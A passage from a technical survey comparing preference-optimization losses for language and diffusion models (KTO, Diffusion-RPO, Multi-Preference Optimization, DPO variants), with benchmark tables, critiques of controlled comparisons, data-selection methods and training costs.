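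The comparison between KTO and Relative Preference Optimization is less clear. On unpaired data, KTO scored higher on both LLaMA2 models but 14 points lower on Mistral. The Relative Preference Optimization experiments used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate, and they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of this size. KTO may therefore have trained too slowly on Mistral. The low rate can't be the whole explanation, because most of their own comparisons also used DPO's default rate and KTO still matched or beat DPO.

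The choice may also depend on the data, because KTO can learn from a batch of only bad answers, while the contrast matrix needs at least one good answer and one bad.

### Extending the contrasts to images

*Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. Computing the probability of a finished image would require summing over every path the steps could have taken, so the method works on one step at a time. It adds known noise to a training image, and the policy and the reference model each predict that noise. In place of h(y), the loss uses half the reference model's squared prediction error minus half the policy's.

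Gu and colleagues also changed the weighting in two ways. They moved the weight outside the logarithm, so that each comparison contributes

−ω_ij log σ(β[h(y_w,i) − h(y_l,j)]).

The weight now sets how much a comparison counts without changing its β. The paper reports better results with this form. It also measures distance with CLIP, which represents text and images as vectors in the same space, so the distance takes both the prompt and the image into account.

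On general image preferences, the gains over DPO were small. SDXL, the larger of two Stable Diffusion models, averaged 28.66 with the new method and 28.08 with DPO on HPSv2, a model trained to predict human preferences. Both methods scored 1.05 on ImageReward, another such model. For the smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method beat DPO on four of five measures, but supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images scored higher than both on most of them. The DPO models were downloaded already trained, so differences in training could account for some of the gap with DPO.

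The gains were much larger when the task was to learn a style. Gu and colleagues took images from a preference dataset, used an editing model to redraw them in the style of Van Gogh, as a sketch or as a winter scene, and labelled the redrawn version as preferred. They measured the difference between the generated images and the preferred training images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

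| Training | Van Gogh | Sketch | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.34 | 20.56 | 16.31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 47.47 | 24.92 | 26.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then Diffusion-RPO | 13.25 | 17.54 | 14.50 |

DPO moved the model away from the target style, while Diffusion-RPO brought it slightly closer. The test used the training prompts, so it measures how well the model fits the training images, not whether it can apply the style to new prompts.

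The temperature sweep on the same model helps show where the gains come from.

| Temperature τ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 score (higher is better) | 27.37 | 27.29 | 27.25 | 27.21 |
| Van Gogh FID (lower is better) | 31.96 | 16.26 | 13.66 | 13.25 |

The best style result came at τ = 5, where the weights are almost uniform and comparisons at distances between 0 and 1 differ in weight by less than a fifth. Uniform weights make sense for this task because every preferred image has the target style and every rejected image lacks it, whatever the prompt. The best HPSv2 score came at τ = 0.01, where an extra distance of 0.05 cuts the weight by a factor of about 150. Nearly all the weight then falls on the closest image, usually the one from the same prompt, so the method is close to DPO. Comparisons across prompts therefore helped most when the preference was the same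 for every prompt, and neither task gives much support to the original idea that related prompts are especially useful.

### Contrasting sets of good and bad answers

Weighted comparisons can also stay within one prompt, where Z(x) cancels. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, divide several answers to a prompt into an accepted set and a rejected set, without ranking the answers inside either. Imagine picking one answer from both sets together, with chances proportional to exp(βh(y)). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the pick comes from the accepted set:

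L = −log[Σ_accepted exp(βh(y)) / Σ_all exp(βh(y))].

With one answer in each set, Multi-Preference Optimization is the same as DPO. With more, one accepted answer with a high implicit reward can make the loss low even if the other accepted answers have low rewards. In the earlier example of two correct answers with implicit rewards of 3 and 0, GraphDPO pushed harder on the weaker answer. Multi-Preference Optimization instead pushes up the stronger answer 20 times as strongly as the weaker one, so it tends to widen the gap between two acceptable answers, which can reduce the variety of a model's output.

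The weighted version uses scores from a reward model. Answers that score above the prompt's average form the accepted set, and the rest form the rejected set. The method multiplies each answer's deviation from the average by a constant α_w and adds the result to βh(y). The paper defines the deviation in two ways. The main text and the code use its absolute value, so the best and worst answers both count more. One appendix keeps the sign, so the worst answers count less. The table shows the push on each of four answers at the start of training, with α_w = 0.2.

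| Score | Unweighted | Absolute deviation | Signed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.16 |
| 7 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.11 |

Only the absolute version fits the stated aim of learning most from outliers. When there are just two answers, the amounts it adds are equal and cancel, which leaves plain DPO. With two answers, the signed version would require a smaller margin when the score gap is larger, which is the opposite of what DPO with an offset does.

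The fairest test used UltraFeedback's existing answers, four per prompt, to train fine-tuned base models. Gupta and colleagues ran all the methods in the table themselves.

| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard (%) | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Best answer against the rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
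| Accepted set against rejected set | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| The same, with deviation weights | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

The weighted version's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was more than three points higher than DPO's for both models, but there was almost no difference on Arena-Hard. Treating every answer except the best as a failure did worse than dividing the answers into two sets, probably because it makes good answers that ranked second less likely.

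The gain was much larger in a second experiment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five answers per prompt, a reward model scored them, and training used the top two and bottom two. The length-controlled win rate was 49.0 per cent without deviation weights and 52.1 with them, against 40.3 for DPO. But Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figure from the SimPO paper, which came out before the reward model that scored their answers, so better labels could explain part of the gap. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the win rate was 28.2 per cent without the weights and 29.5 with them, against 26.8 for DPO, with standard errors of about 1.4 points.

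Gupta and colleagues also prove that a model's bias on any attribute, such as answer length, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of accepted answers per prompt. The proof assumes that the trained model reproduces the average of the accepted answers, but a policy that favours only one of those answers can also satisfy their loss.

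## How the methods compare under equal conditions

Most of the reported gains come from the papers that proposed the methods, and some of their DPO baselines used default settings or came from other papers. A fairer test uses the same starting model, data and evaluation for every loss, and tunes each one with equal care.

Researchers measure stability by comparing scores across runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data. They also track the KL divergence from the reference model and check how quickly results get worse when β or the learning rate changes. A method's data needs are the number of labelled pairs it requires, plus any scores, ties or rankings. Fidelity to the stated preferences is harder to measure, because a model can rank labelled answers correctly and still write bad ones.

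### How well trained models rank pairs

The usual measure of fidelity is accuracy on pairs the model has not seen. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, counting ties as half. For a model trained with DPO, the reward is βh(y).

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the preferred response the higher probability. They consider this measure more relevant in practice because a model generates text from π_θ, not from the ratio π_θ/π_ref.

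The implicit reward and the policy's log-probabilities can rank a pair differently. If the reference model's log-probabilities favour the rejected response by 30 and training narrows this gap to 8, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the policy does not. If the reference model has a gap of c in the wrong direction, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the pair's DPO loss falls to −log σ(βc) or below. At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.05 for a gap of 30 and 0.31 for a gap of 10, compared with a loss of 0.69 at the start of training.

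DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Chen and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues. When the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ranked training pairs.

They also tested finished chat models and found ranking accuracies below 60 per cent on most common preference datasets. The table gives results on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β for a policy that perfectly optimises the DPO or RLHF objective, given the share of judges who preferred each answer.

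| Model | Accuracy, average per token (%) | Ideal (%) | Accuracy, whole answer (%) | Ideal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54 | 98 | 42 | 99 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53 | 97 | 42 | 99 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54 | 73 | 40 | 93 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 53 | 97 | 40 | 99 |

The whole-answer scores are below 50 per cent partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. The UltraFeedback scores in the same study look especially low because a model must put all four answers in the right order, which random guessing would do once in 24 tries.

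But implicit rewards can also rank pairs poorly. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. On this benchmark, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a separately trained reward model of the same size, ranked 70.0 per cent correctly.

### Better ranking does not always mean better answers

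In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Ultra-DPO*, using a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measuring accuracy on unseen pairs. As the KL divergence grew, DPO's accuracy kept improving, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined.

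How much data is enough also depends on which of the two measures is used. He and colleagues trained on 10, 30, 50 and 100 per cent of Anthropic's dialogues and tuned each method separately at each size. Accuracy levelled off at about half the data, but the win rate kept improving well past that point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would stop collecting labels too early.

Ranking accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between losses. Win rates measure the generated text directly, but they depend on the judge, which is usually another model.

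### Twenty losses on one mathematics task

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) is one of the broadest controlled comparisons. It covers DPO and 19 other preference losses in the same codebase, with five seeds each. All 100 runs started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and used the same pairs, which the model had generated by attempting GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The score is the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems answered correctly.

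| Loss | Main change, as Li describes it | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Supervised fine-tuning built in | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | Preference-weighted | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | Self-play | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | Squared loss | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CalDPO | Calibrated margin | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
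| CPO | Contrastive, no reference model | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.22 |
| GPO | Generalised loss | 50.98 | 2.41 | +1.21 | 0.44 |
| RobustDPO | Distributionally robust | 50.89 | 2.13 | +1.12 | 0.44 |
| CDPO | Conservative | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| KTO | Unpaired feedback | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | Hinge loss | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | – | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| ODPO | Online | 48.37 | 3.20 | −1.39 | 0.45 |
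| APO | Anchored | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.32 |
| EXO | Exponentiated gradient | 47.52 | 2.92 | −2.24 | 0.21 |
| FocalPO | Focal loss | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.17 |
| RDPO | Robust divergence penalty | 46.79 | 2.47 | −2.97 | 0.084 |
| BetaDPO | Adaptive β | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | Alpha-divergence, no reference model | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | Length-normalised, no reference model | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

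With 19 comparisons, the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about one false positive. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. No loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

### What the study can and cannot detect

The test was too weak to show that the losses perform equally. DPO's scores varied so much between seeds that ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. A loss with the same spread as DPO would have needed a lead of about six points. Li writes that five seeds give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point gain, but the study's own p-values contradict this.

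A bug in the training code also fed the data in the same order whatever the seed, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss value. In the test, the models always output the most likely token, so identical models would give identical answers. The table nevertheless lists a spread for every loss, and it is unclear what those spreads measure.

After fixing the bug, Li reran DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning with three seeds each. DPO's standard deviation fell from 2.27 points to 0.61. IPO's mean was 3.2 points higher than DPO's, and each IPO run beat all three DPO runs. Li puts the typical effect of the loss function at about one point, but this rerun suggests that it can be larger. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions scored 54.4 per cent, higher than any of the four preference losses.

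The study used default settings, which probably hurt SimPO. At β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 5 to reach the target. Answers rarely differ by that much, so nearly every pair keeps a weight of about 0.6, however well the policy ranks the two responses. The study also used the learning rate at which Çağatan and Akgün saw SimPO over-optimise a 1-billion-parameter model.

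Yet SimPO came first in Li's separate comparison of five methods at 7 billion parameters. These runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The strict score accepts only answers in a set format, while the lenient score also accepts answers in other formats.

| Training, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, strict (%) | GSM8K, lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |
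| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's lead depends on the scoring rule. With lenient scoring, it drops to fourth place and DPO comes first. The two seeds at this size gave identical results for DPO and SimPO, so each score effectively comes from one run, with a standard error of about one point from the test set alone. Li attributes the reversal to model size, because LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters. But the untrained model at that size gave correct answers in the required format only about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent under lenient scoring, so that comparison mostly measures formatting.

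The differences between losses also nearly disappeared outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods that Li tested on MATH, a harder set of problems, scored within 0.54 points of each other. On three general reasoning benchmarks, their averages were within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

The list of losses also has no tie-aware loss and no loss that contrasts answers to different prompts. Its ODPO is online DPO, not DPO with an offset. The DPOP entry is described only as "Pref.-weighted optimization", so its second place isn't clear evidence for DPO-Positive.

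### Comparisons with tuned settings

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight losses instead of relying on defaults, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses are pairwise, which means they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and also push each answer's score towards a level of its own. The table shows win rates on Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4o, and on Arena-Hard.

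| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

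On summaries, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of each other. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss scores higher than every pointwise one, and the same split appeared with Mistral-7B. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance one time in 70. The confidence intervals of the pairwise losses, about two points either way, overlap. SimPO performed clearly worst in Li's study but has the highest score here, which supports the view that its settings caused the earlier result.

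Tuning mattered more than most choices of loss function. ASFT originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised its win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.3 points. For ORPO, the gains were 7.0 and 3.5 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on moving the scores of all answers to a prompt up or down together. Pairwise losses are unaffected by such shifts, which is also why they allow likelihood displacement. A loss that prevents displacement by controlling absolute scores may therefore waste some capacity in the same way.

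They also found evidence against one common remedy, the supervised term that ORPO and ASFT normally include. When training started from a fine-tuned model, keeping this term lowered ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 24.1 to 13.4 per cent and ASFT's from 16.4 to 11.4 per cent. Pang, Zhu and colleagues saw a similar drop on the same dataset, although the term greatly helped with mathematical reasoning.

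### Rankings that change with the task

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using more than 3,500 training runs. For each method, they tried three values of each of three settings. They used an online version of DPO. The table gives win rates against the supervised model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model.

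| Method | Reddit summaries (%) | Anthropic's dialogues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points. The judge is also right only about 70 per cent of the time. If its errors are random, a true win rate of 80 per cent would be measured as 62 per cent, so the real differences may be larger than the measured ones.

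IPO's result on dialogue is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with three seeds per method, both on the fixed pairs and on new answers that a reward model labelled during training. They scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model and used GPT-5.2 to compare them with the supervised model's answers.

| Method | Win rate, fixed pairs (%) | Win rate, online (%) | Reward, fixed pairs | Reward, online |
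|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 81.7 ± 1.8 | 6.56 ± 0.26 | 7.55 ± 1.75 |
| IPO | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 83.4 ± 0.5 | 8.54 ± 0.05 | 8.92 ± 0.17 |
| SimPO | 83.0 ± 1.2 | 81.2 ± 1.1 | 6.67 ± 0.34 | 7.88 ± 1.56 |

IPO does as well as DPO here, so its failure in Spangher and colleagues' study was probably due to the model or the settings. The three win rates on fixed pairs are within 1.5 points of each other. Online training made DPO's results much less repeatable, with a spread in reward nearly seven times as large.

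IPO's rewards varied least between seeds, and IPO was also the most repeatable method in Li's corrected rerun, as one would expect from a loss with a finite target. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread.

### How much depends on the data

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) changed the dataset while keeping the loss and settings fixed. They used DPO to train two fine-tuned models on each of five public preference datasets, one of which is named ORPO, like the loss. They averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks.

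| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B, average (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, average (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 | 68.1 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 78.0 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 73.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 75.7 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 71.1 |

IFEval scores differ by almost eight points between the best and worst datasets. In Cho and colleagues' comparison of four losses on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, they differed by less than two. The experiments also differ in other ways, and the datasets vary in size as well as quality, so this is only a rough guide to how much the choice of dataset or loss matters.

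Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched only 70 to 80 per cent of the labels. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's errors, but many pairs are probably mislabelled or nearly tied. They then combined the five datasets and removed noisy and redundant examples. The result, UltraMix, is 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO and gives better scores on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality alone or reward alone was not enough.

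### Choosing prompts and pairs

A developer with a limited budget for labels can choose prompts where the answers differ most. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a measure for this. For each prompt:

1. Sample several answers from the starting model and score them with a reward model.
2. For each ordered pair of answers, compute the probability σ(r_i − r_j) that the first beats the second.
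3. Take the variance of these probabilities. Their mean is always ½, because each pair appears in both orders.

Two answers with rewards of 2 and 0 have win probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the variance of these probabilities is 0.145. If the rewards are 0.2 and 0, the variance is only 0.0025. The maximum variance is 0.25.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, which is computed from the policy's implicit rewards. This bound can't apply as it stands to pairs labeled by a judge. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so the variance is also zero, but DPO still gives each pair a weight of 0.5. The idea makes more sense if the variance is computed from the judge's preferences instead. If two answers are almost equally good, repeated labels would be close to coin flips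 and their effects would mostly cancel.

High-variance prompts gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than random or low-variance prompts. With UltraFeedback's original annotations, the top 10 per cent of prompts worked better than the full dataset. Selecting prompts by variance also beat selecting them by reward gap, even with reward models of only 1 or 3 billion parameters.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, argue that some pairs make a model worse even if their labels are correct. Let q_w and q_l be the usefulness of the two answers to a particular user, and u_w and u_l their probabilities relative to the reference model. The estimated benefit of a small DPO step is then proportional to

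σ(−d)(u_w q_w − u_l q_l).

At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the pairs with the largest difference in usefulness help most. Suppose q_w = 0.9 and q_l = 0.6, and that later in training the rejected response has become twice as likely while the preferred one is as likely as before. The bracket is then 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so training on the pair should do harm by suppressing a fairly good answer that the model often gives.

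But this result depends on the zero point of the usefulness scale. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores changes the bracketed term to 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, although the answers are the same. The formula also assumes that the two answers' gradients barely overlap, but strong overlap is one of the main causes of likelihood displacement.

### Use in published recipes

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly use DPO or a close variant. The report on Jais 2 gives the plain DPO loss, Ministral 3 and Phoenix-VL 1.5 were trained with online DPO, and Bielik 11B v2 was trained with DPO-Positive. None of these methods is tie-aware, listwise or cross-prompt. These few reports may not be typical, and Djuhera and colleagues note that most developers of frontier models don't disclose their preference data.

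### What each method costs

Training takes about the same time with losses that use the same two answers. In Li's measurements on one GPU, training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 360 minutes with DPO, 335 with IPO and 330 with SimPO. KTO took 460, probably because it needs extra passes to estimate its reference point. Storing the reference model's probabilities in advance would remove most of SimPO's speed advantage.

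Collecting labels and training on longer lists require the most extra resources. The table compares each method with DPO on existing pairs. The settings listed are in addition to β and the learning rate.

| Method | Extra labels | Extra computation | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | None | Almost none | Penalty strength λ |
| Supervised term | None | Almost none | Weight α; sum or average over tokens |
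| Bounded-DPO | None | Almost none | Mixing weight μ |
| DPO with Penalization | None | One generated answer per prompt, plus training passes on it | Penalty weight and the penalty's own settings |
| χPO and SquaredPO | None | Almost none | Clipping range for χPO |
| Trust-region DPO | None | Reference model stays in memory | Update rate α or interval τ |
| SimPO | None | Less than DPO, with no reference model | Target margin γ |
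| Tie-aware losses | Ties, or a rule for finding them | Almost none | Threshold α or tie parameter ν |
| Losses with rating gaps | A score for each answer | One scoring pass if a model gives the scores | Strength or scale of the gap, in most versions |
| Preference comparisons | Judgements of which preference is stronger | About 1.24 times the training time | Maximum offset; number of comparisons |
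| Listwise losses | Scores or a ranking for each list | With eight answers, about four times as much per prompt | List length; others vary by method |
| Relative Preference Optimization | None | Prompt embeddings | Temperature τ; embedding model |
| KTO | None; one good-or-bad label per answer is enough | Extra passes for the reference point | Weights λ_D and λ_U |
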